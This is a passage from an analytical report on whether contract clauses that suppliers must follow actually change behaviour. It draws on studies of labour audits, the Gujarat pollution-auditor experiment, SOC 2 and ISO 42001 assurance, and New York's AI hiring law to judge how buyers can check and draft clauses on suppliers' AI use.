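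*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) later tested this idea more directly. The study followed more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries while the company promoted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to cut waste and delays. It compared changes at factories that adopted lean manufacturing with changes at other factories over the same period. Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in noncompliance with standards that mainly concerned wages and hours. Health and safety did not improve, perhaps because better scheduling does not fix hazards such as blocked fire exits.

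The translation bureau's leak had a similar cause to the factories' overtime, since the translator was short of time. A buyer may prevent the next leak more reliably by sending the manual a week earlier, or by paying for an approved tool, than by sending a stricter clause.

### Good scores without good conditions

Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, looked for signs that buyers' efforts improved conditions for workers at factories in China that supplied two companies, a clothing supplier and a home-products retailer. Harvard Business School's summary of the study reports that violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security contributions were no less common at factories that had better audit scores, had supplied the buyer for longer or sold it more of their output.

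Foreign-owned, remote and larger factories tended to have fewer violations. Among Nike's suppliers, however, smaller factories scored better and foreign ownership made no clear difference. Results from two buyers in one country can't show which pattern is more common, but the disagreement is a reason not to choose which suppliers to inspect by size alone.

Kuruvilla and colleagues blame opacity, meaning it is hard to see what suppliers do and which measures produce which results. Riles (2021) gives one reason in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of Kuruvilla's later book. A factory may follow several buyers' codes at once, under local laws and customs that differ between countries, so a buyer cannot easily tell which of its demands helped. This is close to the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

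The plating shop's 12 customers would have the same difficulty. If each sent its own AI clause and the shop leaked nothing, each customer could credit its clause, although the shop may have had nothing worth leaking.

### Whether orders follow compliance

Codes of conduct are supposed to work partly because suppliers want more orders. In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke (2018) tested whether good conditions do bring more orders. Their data came from a sourcing agent, a company that finds and inspects factories for retailers, and covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries between 2009 and 2012.

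In 2012, factories that complied with the agent's code received 64% more orders by value than those that did not. They were also larger, delivered more punctually and made better products, so compliance may explain little of the difference. The researchers therefore compared each factory with itself in other years and found that its orders rose by about 4% when it moved into compliance, with a plausible range of 1% to 7%. The effect was clear only in clothing, the industry that campaigners against sweatshops had targeted most.

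A 4% rise in sales is a weak incentive if it comes from selling more goods. Suppose a factory sells $2.5 million a year through the agent at a profit of 2%. Complying brings in another $100,000 of orders but only $2,000 of profit, which might not pay for a new ventilation fan. If buyers instead pay 4% more for the same goods, the factory keeps nearly the whole $100,000. The records contained only total sales, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from price. They also left out orders from the factories' other customers, which may have fallen. And 72% of the yearly ratings were still in the noncompliant range.

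In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) used more detailed records, but from only one buyer, a North American sportswear and equipment brand they call Active. Active bought from about 70 factories at a time and had a good reputation on labour standards. The researchers matched 1,940 violations with 6,403 purchase orders from 2012 to 2015.

The researchers found no evidence in any of their tests that fewer violations led to more orders. When a factory moved from the half with fewer violations to the half with more, its orders in the next season rose by about $243,000. That estimate is imprecise and could be as low as $21,000, and some of the other tests showed no clear effect. Changes in price or late deliveries did not explain the pattern.

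For example, Active sent mixed signals to one clothing factory. In October 2014, inspectors found that the factory had falsified records to hide Sunday work. Active's compliance staff met the managers and pressed them to change, while its purchasing staff placed $2.3 million of orders over the next three months, few of them urgent. The factory then fixed all but one of its violations, but Active still dropped it because its quality had declined and its deliveries were late.

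Active did sometimes drop factories over bad conditions. It stopped buying from 13 factories during the study, ten of them in the worse half for violations. According to its records, labour standards were the reason for about one in five of its decisions to drop a factory. Poor conditions clearly did not help a supplier keep Active's orders, though the numbers are small and factories with many violations may have had other faults.

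There was nothing between a warning and dismissal. Most products each came from a single factory, and moving one elsewhere could take months of samples. Several purchasing staff treated compliance as a yes-or-no matter, and compliance managers did not attend the meetings where orders were allocated. Long, stable relationships, often recommended as a way to improve conditions, also made it harder to reward a factory for improving.

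The two studies are compatible because the agent served hundreds of retailers, some of which could shift an order to a better-rated factory, while Active was usually tied to its existing factory. A buyer of plated brackets is more like Active. Replacing an approved plater is slow, so the buyer is unlikely to move the work just because the plating shop's AI policy is slightly worse than a competitor's.

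Microsoft's supplier programme has the same gap. It blocks new orders to a supplier that misses a deadline but gives nothing extra to one that trains its translators well.

### A safety duty that buyers enforced together

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied thousands of inspections by a large auditing company. Suppliers improved more when they were more likely to face public criticism and when their buyers had more to fear from it. They also improved more under a cooperative approach and when auditors were well trained. These findings are associations, and buyers that choose a cooperative approach may also help their suppliers in ways the inspection reports don't record.

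In *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices*, Bird, Short and Toffel (2019) examined conditions inside the supplier, such as how it pays its workers and whether they have a union. How workers are paid can easily undermine a rule. A sewing-machine operator paid by the piece loses money whenever she stops for a safety check, just as a freelance translator paid by the page loses money by checking a machine translation carefully.

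The strongest test of whether buyers can change a supplier's practice is an experiment in Bangladesh. In 2013 Rana Plaza, a building that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers. A group of mostly North American retailers and brands then formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Bangladeshi law required factories above a certain size to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many had no functioning committee.

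For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Laura Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance to enforce this duty in a random selection of 84 factories, while the others waited. Random selection should have made the two groups alike in everything else, including how much their owners cared about safety, so a later difference between them could be attributed to the enforcement.

Enforcement made factories more likely to obey the law, and the committees worked somewhat better. Safety improved slightly, mainly in factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Serious accidents are too rare for a study of 84 factories to show whether the committees saved lives.

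This buyer-led duty changed practice, but it had unusual support. It was already law, it required one specific thing, and the buyers enforced it together, so a factory could not easily escape it by switching to another buyer in the group. Even so, enforcement could not make up for poor management. A small firm with no one to organise its software might, like the badly managed factories, do more work in response to an AI clause without becoming any safer.

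### Who gains and who loses in Costa Rica

A clause can improve conditions at the suppliers it covers but make other people worse off. Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible Sourcing?*, studied rules on pay and working conditions that multinational companies imposed on suppliers in Costa Rica from 2009. They tracked suppliers before and after a customer introduced such rules by combining the dates of nearly all these programmes with records of sales between firms and of what each employer paid its workers.

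The rules led suppliers to raise the pay of low-wage workers. They also reduced the suppliers' sales and employment, and low-wage workers made up a smaller share of the remaining staff.

The estimates of what happened outside the covered suppliers come from an economic model. In the model, these suppliers needed fewer low-wage workers, so more people competed for jobs at other firms, which lowered wages there. Higher costs also raised prices for everybody. The roughly one third of low-wage workers who already had jobs at covered suppliers gained, while most of the others lost. The fall in suppliers' sales comes directly from the records, but the estimated losses elsewhere depend on the model's assumptions about how easily workers change jobs and how much costs raise prices.

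Data on the covered suppliers' pay alone would have made the programmes look successful. A buyer could misjudge an AI clause in a similar way. Suppose a company demands a costly certificate from 20 translation bureaus, and the eight smallest withdraw. The remaining 12 all have the certificate, so the company reports full compliance, even though possibly none of them has changed how its translators work. The company might still be safer if the eight were the careless ones. If they left because of the cost, it has lost eight suppliers and may be no safer.

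### Affirmative action in federal contracts

The best evidence that a contract duty can change how ordinary employers behave comes from US government contracts. In 1965 President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors not to discriminate and to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote groups that employers had excluded. Contractors also had to include the duty in their subcontracts unless an exemption applied, which made it a flow-down clause.

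Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more also had to write a yearly plan. In it, they compared the share of women and minorities in each job group with their share of the qualified people available, and set goals where the job group fell short. An office in the Department of Labor reviewed some contractors and could bar a firm from federal work, but seldom did.

Comparing how contractors and other firms changed over time is better than comparing them at a single point, because they differ in size, industry and location. Suppose 10% of a contractor's staff are Black, compared with 7% at a firm without contracts. The contractor may simply be in a city with more Black residents. But if its share rose from 9% to 10% after it won its first contract, while the other firm's rose from 6.8% to 7% over the same years, the contractor gained 0.8 percentage points more.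 If the city's racial makeup stayed much the same, it can't explain the larger gain.

Fidan Ana Kurtulus (2016), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, made this kind of comparison for more than 100,000 large firms between 1973 and 2003. Black and Native American women and men gained the most. Much of the change came within four years of a firm becoming a contractor. Progress was fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s and then slowed considerably.

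*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Conrad Miller, 2017) compares workplaces that came under the duty at different times. Five years after a workplace first came under it, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or eight people in a workplace of 1,000. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the firm stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that this was partly because employers had found better ways to assess applicants and had no reason to abandon them.

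The share kept rising without the duty, so something else may have been driving it all along. The timing counts against this, because the increase began sharply when the duty did. But winning a contract also makes a firm grow, and a growing firm can change its workforce faster than one that isn't hiring. Comparing firms over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Both studies used the workforce reports that larger private employers file with the government. The filing threshold was generally 100 employees, or 50 for contractors, so the results provide little evidence about a plating shop with 30 employees or a bureau with eight.

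President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, and gave contractors 90 days to wind down their work under it. Separate laws requiring affirmative action for disabled people and veterans remained in force. The revoking order also told agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. It made compliance with that law material under the False Claims Act, so a false certification could lead to a fraud case. The government thus replaced a duty to count and report on a workforce with one that depends mainly on a signed statement.

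### Whether an AI exhibit has the same support

In Bangladesh and in federal contracting, suppliers could lose orders, someone kept checking compliance, people besides the buyer had an interest in enforcement, and the results were fairly easy to see. No study has separated these conditions well enough to show which mattered most. Usually only some of them hold when a firm that barely uses AI signs an AI exhibit.

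Both invented firms could lose orders over an AI clause, but not necessarily for doing something risky. The plating shop could lose one by returning a questionnaire late or by honestly answering "unknown". The bureau would lose one over the pasted chapter only if the customer found out. Both firms therefore have more reason to be careful with their answers than with their use of AI.

The share of a supplier's output that a buyer takes may also matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that suppliers were more likely to resolve violations when the buyer inspecting them took more of their output. Kuruvilla and colleagues found no such benefit, and Nike's factories scored slightly worse when they made more for Nike. Locke and colleagues suggest that a factory with several demanding customers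 may learn from all of them. The plating shop could learn from its 12 customers in this way if they all asked it to keep drawings out of AI tools, but if each sent a different form, it would mainly learn how to fill in forms.

**Repeated checks.** Federal contractors reported their workforce every year, and the Alliance kept following up on the safety committees. Most AI clauses rely on a signature and perhaps a right to ask for records later. Repeated checks on AI use could take much less work than factory inspections. At the bureau, it might take an hour to look at the tool's settings and talk to the translators.

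Rules are more likely to change practice when the people involved have a reason to enforce them. Workers on a safety committee are protecting themselves, and an applicant who suspects discrimination has a reason to complain. Research at Cornell University found that compliance with safety and labour laws rises significantly when workers can bargain with managers over conditions, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*.

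A ban on AI tools has no such supporters inside the bureau. It protects a customer the translators may never meet, and it makes their deadlines harder to meet. A translator who sees a colleague paste a chapter into an online AI tool gains nothing by reporting it, unless the work is for the government and she can claim a reward for exposing a false statement. Public pressure is just as unlikely, because campaigners won't organise a boycott over how a plating shop prepares its quotations.

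Translators may support a different rule, one that requires a named translator to check every page at a price that covers the time. Many worry that clients will use machines to cut their pay, and they would rather be paid to check a translation properly than put their names to a bad one, so they have a reason to insist on such a clause.

Anyone with access to the payroll can count employees, and an inspector can find out whether a committee meets, but other results are harder to observe. *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks* (Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter) reports that private rules may somewhat improve benefits, working hours and safety, but not necessarily rights such as joining a union or bargaining collectively.

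The leak of a confidential manual is among the harder breaches to detect. A translator can paste the text into a website in a few seconds, and the buyer sees only the finished translation. The buyer can check whether the bureau has an approved tool and blocks the others, but this shows only that a leak is less likely, because a translator can still use her own phone.

Errors are easier to find. The buyer can have someone compare ten pages of the translation with the original, and a machining company can measure the coating on a sample of brackets. Neither needs to know whether the supplier used AI. If the coating is too thin, the machining company can reject the brackets under its existing quality terms, whether the mistake came from the gauge's software or a tired inspector.

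## Checking the answers: questionnaires, certificates and audits

A buyer that doubts a supplier's answer about AI can ask for more documents, rely on an outside auditor, or look for itself. The table lists six ways to check, ordered roughly from least to most expensive for the buyer.

| Check | What it can reveal about AI use | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the person answering knows and is willing to admit | Tools that person has never heard of |
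| Attestation with evidence | Settings, invoices or training records on the day somebody copied them | Whatever the supplier left out |
| Certificate | Whether the supplier had procedures for the work the certificate covers | Other work, and what staff do between visits |
| Auditor the supplier hires | Settings, logs and what staff say in interviews | Private phones, and faults the auditor prefers not to report |
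| Buyer's own test of the work | Errors in what the supplier delivered | Leaks, and which tool caused an error |
| Unannounced inspection of suppliers picked at random | Screens and habits on an ordinary day | Use that left no trace |

The order can change. Comparing ten pages of a translation with the original takes 50 minutes at the five minutes a page assumed earlier, and that time costs far less than a certificate. Buyers may ask for certificates so often because the supplier pays for them, while the buyer would pay for the comparison.

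A buyer who tests the work will find common faults much more easily than rare ones. If 5% of a manual's pages contain a serious error, a random sample of ten pages has a 40% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a sample of 30 pages has a 79% chance. If only one page in 200 is wrong, a sample of ten will probably not include a faulty page. A buyer worried about a few instructions where an error would be dangerous should therefore check the pages containing them first and sample the rest.

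### Whether questionnaires predict incidents

There is little evidence that a supplier's answers predict its later security incidents, and the most relevant study comes from insurance. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Firms that said they used automated tools to apply secure settings to their computers were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. A second login step made a clear difference only if the firm used it for all its important systems and accounts.

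Answers can therefore be informative, at least when the question is about a specific practice. But firms that apply secure settings automatically probably do many other things well, so the settings may explain only part of their better results. A firm that misleads its insurer also risks losing its cover when it needs it. A supplier seldom faces such a direct penalty for giving a customer a wrong answer, so its answers may predict less.

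For AI, the result supports asking about specific practices, such as which tool the bureau used for the last manual and who checked the output.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

Many buyers accept a SOC 2 report in place of their own questions. In the report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data, following standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy) that the report gives as much assurance as an audit of financial statements, but is not a certification. Each report can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies can both truthfully say they "have SOC 2" even though their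 accountants examined different things.

A buyer has to read the report to learn what the accountant tested and which tests failed. A "type 1" report covers only the design of the controls on a given date, while a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Either type may leave out the company's own suppliers. For example, the maker of a translation tool could have a clean report that excludes the AI company whose model processes the text.

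The translation bureau is probably too small to have its own SOC 2 report, but it could show a client the one for its approved tool. That report might be good evidence that the tool's maker restricts access to customers' text and deletes it on time, but it would be no evidence that the bureau's translators use the tool instead of a free website.

The quality of the accountant's work also varies. Dozens of software companies help firms prepare for SOC 2, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quotes an accountant at Schellman on template reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The article warns that a rushed examiner may take the client's word on matters that need testing. If an examiner asks the bureau's owner whether anyone uses AI and writes down "no", the buyer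 gets the same answer a questionnaire would have produced, at a much higher price.

Established accountants have a commercial reason to criticise cheaper competitors. The software companies reply that their tools make the reports more efficient and accessible, and the critics agree that automated evidence collection saves time. An automatic record of a setting may be better evidence than a screenshot the client chose.

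### The dispute over Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous former client accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of arranging fake reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports the claim that Delve used supposedly American auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign firms. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the former client also alleged that audit conclusions existed before the audited period had ended, and that controls were counted as effective despite missing evidence.

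Delve denies this. It says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports, and that what its accuser calls pre-filled evidence was only standard templates. Its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and several clients announced moves to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Neither reaction proves the allegations, and in late May Chio (2026) still described them as allegations in *The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*.

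Whoever is right in the dispute, a buyer cannot tell from a single report whether the auditor tested anything if many reports share the same wording. In May the AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that in suspicious cases they should compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A large buyer can do the same with the reports its suppliers have sent.

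### What an ISO 42001 certificate shows

To get a certificate under ISO 42001, published in December 2023, a firm must have an AI policy, assign responsibility, assess risks and the effects on people, and review how well its system works. An outside certification body examines documents and interviews staff, usually issues a certificate for three years, and returns each year for a shorter check.

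A certificate holder has shown that it had a working method for dealing with AI in the part of its business that the certificate covers, but not that any particular AI system is accurate or that staff keep to the approved tools. A translation bureau could get a certificate for its machine-translation service while its other translators, outside the certificate's scope, paste chapters into a free website.

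A management method matters for a company that runs AI for others, as many of the suppliers that Microsoft asks for a certificate do, because one bad change can affect thousands of customers. The plating shop would mostly be certifying that it can manage the AI assistant in its word processor. Either way, the certified firm normally chooses and pays the certification body, an arrangement that has done serious damage in other kinds of audit.

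### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there that could pollute heavily have to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution in three seasons and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

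The existing system sensibly required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors often did not take all the measurements.

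The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to hire this kind of auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system for two years.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
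| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning |

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only about 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were.

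The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, where honest reports no longer lost them clients, so better auditors replacing worse ones cannot explain the drop.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and many of them were still over it. Those plants had the most reason to cut because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

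The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the ordinary system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose, but the bribe has to be larger if an engineer may repeat the reading next week.

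The regulator's power mattered as well. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a polluter. A buyer that never changes its orders in response to audits should expect honest auditing to achieve less.

A company with 20 translation bureaus could copy the design. It would assign an auditor to each bureau, pay every auditor the same fee from its own budget, and send a second auditor to repeat four of the visits unannounced. At an illustrative €600 a visit, the audits would cost €12,000 and the repeat visits another €2,400. The repeat visits would detect less than they did in Gujarat, where a chimney was usually still smoking ten days later, because a chapter pasted into an AI tool may leave no trace. They would still show whether the first auditor had opened the settings and spoken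 to the translators.

### Which auditors report more violations

The study of factory inspections by Short and colleagues supports the same conclusion for codes of conduct. It covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021), a video summary of the research, reports that audits found fewer violations when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit. Audit teams also found fewer when they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

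Because nobody assigned these auditors at random, fewer reported violations may sometimes mean better conditions. A team on its second visit may find less because the supplier fixed the problems found on the first, and a supplier willing to pay for an audit may be more careful than average. But the Gujarat study shows that payment can change what the same auditor reports, so leniency plausibly explains at least part of the pattern.

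The finding about training matters most for AI, because a new auditor may not know what to check. Even an experienced factory auditor who is new to the plating shop might check that it has an AI policy but not ask whether the coating-thickness gauge discards readings. A returning auditor would know about the gauge but might have become friendly with the owner. A buyer could limit both problems by replacing one member of a two-person audit team each year.

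### Random inspections and injuries

Besides producing a report, an inspection can change what a firm does. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not.

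Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales. The lower costs make it less likely that inspected firms had just become reluctant to report injuries, because serious injuries account for most of the cost and are hard to hide.

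The same researchers later studied a federal inspection programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate (described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*). Their *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented about twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

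Government inspectors can fine a firm and order it to fix a hazard, and a hazard such as a missing machine guard is easy to see. A buyer's inspector has only the rights in the contract and must look for AI use, which is mostly invisible. The results therefore support random visits to suppliers with real exposure, but they don't show that such visits would cut AI leaks by 9% or by any other amount.

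Better targeting should carry over more easily. If 60 of a buyer's 1,000 suppliers hold confidential documents and the buyer can afford 20 inspections, it could draw the 20 at random from those 60. Each would then have a one-in-three chance of a visit, compared with one in 50 if the buyer drew from all 1,000. The plating shop would probably not be among the 60, so its office manager could spend the time on quotations instead.

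### New York's hiring law

New York City has already tried to enforce an AI rule that relies on what firms disclose. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees seeking promotion. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use such tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion. An employer can therefore buy scoring software, decide that its recruiters make the actual decision, and publish nothing.

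In early 2024, few employers had published bias audits or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audits and 13 notices. Outsiders could not tell whether a missing audit meant that an employer was breaking the law, used no such tool, or had decided that the law did not cover its tool.

The city had more power to find out but made little use of it. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Employers might dispute some of these, but much of the gap must come from how the two teams checked,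 since they reviewed the same companies.

The review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance checks and poor complaint handling, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints cannot easily reveal these cases, since applicants often do not know that a tool has screened them.

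The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that the comptroller had also reviewed the city government's own AI and criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. The city answered that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, which is encouraging but cannot show how many the agencies left out.

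A buyer that sends an AI questionnaire and follows up only on the "yes" answers repeats the city's mistake. Checking a few "no" answers at random would give the buyer some idea of how many are wrong.

### Testing the statement "we do not use AI"

An auditor can prove that a firm uses AI by finding one example. When a firm says it uses none, the auditor can never check everything that answer covers, and can only look in the likely places and report what they find.

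Software settings are the easiest place to start. They show whether an AI feature is on and sometimes who can use it, and many business accounts also record when somebody used it or changed a setting. Without that record, the auditor sees only the current settings, and the owner may have switched the feature off just before the audit.

Invoices and card statements go back years and are hard to change, but they would not show the free website that the bureau's translator used.

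Network logs can fill part of that gap by listing the websites that office computers contacted and, in some cases, how much data they sent. Encryption normally hides the text, so a visit to an AI website doesn't prove that anyone pasted a customer's manual there. The logs also miss phones on mobile connections and freelancers working at home, and a small firm's router may keep only a few days of records or none. An owner should tell staff before searching their browsing records, and in many countries privacy law limits what she may collect.

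The work itself may contain clues. If one translator delivers a 50,000-word manual after five working days, the auditor has good reason to ask how, because many professionals translate about 2,500 words a day and would need about 20 working days. The translator may have had help from a colleague or reused an earlier version of the manual. Long passages that match the output of a popular translation tool word for word are another clue, although short technical sentences often have only one natural translation.

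Software meant to detect AI-written text provides weaker evidence. It sometimes flags human writing and misses AI text that a person has edited, such as a machine translation that a translator has corrected. A buyer should not reject work or accuse anyone because of a detector's score alone.

These traces can be stronger evidence together than separately. At the bureau, the auditor finds no AI subscription and no AI feature switched on. But the log shows that a computer sent data to a translation website on the afternoon before a chapter was due, and the translator finished 30 pages that day. The auditor can ask her about that afternoon. If she had used her own phone, the log would not have recorded it, and only the speed of her work would give the auditor a reason to ask.

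An audit can also miss a breach by chance. If the translator pasted text in one job out of 50 and the auditor examines ten jobs at random, the auditor has only a 20% chance of picking that job. Back-checks in Gujarat were equally likely, and they were part of a system that made auditors far more honest. But the auditors there knew the odds in advance, and in the second year their pay depended on the result.

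The manual or settings of the plating shop's coating-thickness gauge should show whether its software discards readings automatically. If neither does, the auditor can measure a few finished brackets with another gauge and compare the results with the shop's test report.

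## Writing a clause that controls risk, and judging one already in force

Even a thorough audit can only check what the clause asks for, so much depends on the wording. Anyone drafting an AI clause, or judging one already in force, can ask four questions about each duty in it:

1. Does it require someone to act differently?
2. Does that act reduce a named harm?
3. Would anyone see a breach?
4. Does whoever sees it have a reason and the power to respond?

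If the answer to the first question is "no", the clause requires only documents, so even an honest supplier can comply only on paper. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells similarly criticizes the EU's model clauses, which by design contain no substantive constraints on how anyone develops or uses AI. An authority that attaches them to a contract without adding such constraints changes little.

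If the answer to the second question is "no", the supplier does real work without any benefit. If the answer to the third or fourth is "no", the duty may be a good one, but a supplier in a hurry can sign and change nothing. The result is again paperwork compliance, this time by the supplier's choice rather than the drafter's.

The buyer has to ask the questions again at each tier to find dilution. If a duty passes the test for the prime contractor but fails it for a freelancer, it has weakened between them.

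| Where the "no" appears | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Paperwork compliance built into the clause | The translation bureau must have an AI policy, whatever the policy contains |
| Question 2 | Work that does not reduce the harm | The plating shop registers programs that never receive a customer's drawing |
| Question 3 or 4 | Paperwork compliance is the easy choice | The bureau signs a ban that nobody checks |
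| Any question, but only at a lower tier | Dilution | The bureau obeys the ban but leaves it out of a freelancer's agreement |

A form popular with American state and local governments does badly on this test. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks companies that sell AI to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed sheets. On training data, 22 got the lowest of three scores, and one vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. The Coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, so a vague answer passes.

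The researchers don't attribute this to bad faith. Vendors expect competitors to read the sheets, and many build on another company's model and can't find out how it was trained. The sheets described intended uses well, and some agencies got better answers later by using them to start a conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the form and adding audits, trials or tests.

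### Drafting in seven steps

A buyer should start by naming the harm in terms a supplier can act on. GSA's final clause lets the government evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant, and a contractor can hardly avoid such content if it can't tell what counts. The clause is more useful where it defines a category of records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The definition is long, but a contractor could learn from it that usage logs can be sensitive even when no single prompt is.

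It also helps to keep unrelated aims out of the clause. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, accepts that the March draft addressed real gaps, such as weak exit rights and too little authority to test systems. She objects that GSA combined buyer protections with sourcing rules and political conditions in "one overburdened clause".

The second step is to choose a trigger that follows from the harm, preferably a fact the buyer already knows, such as having sent the supplier a confidential document. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) suggested sorting AI by its role in the work. "Incidental" use means AI embedded in commercial tools, "supporting" use helps with the work without driving the result, and "core" use produces the deliverable or makes decisions. The Coalition wanted GSA's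 clause to cover only core use. That would suit a buyer worried about errors, but it would miss many leaks. A translator who runs a manual through a chatbot to extract a list of technical terms makes only supporting use of AI, but still sends the manual outside the bureau.

Third comes a short path for low-use firms. It should be at the top of the clause, so that they can stop reading there.

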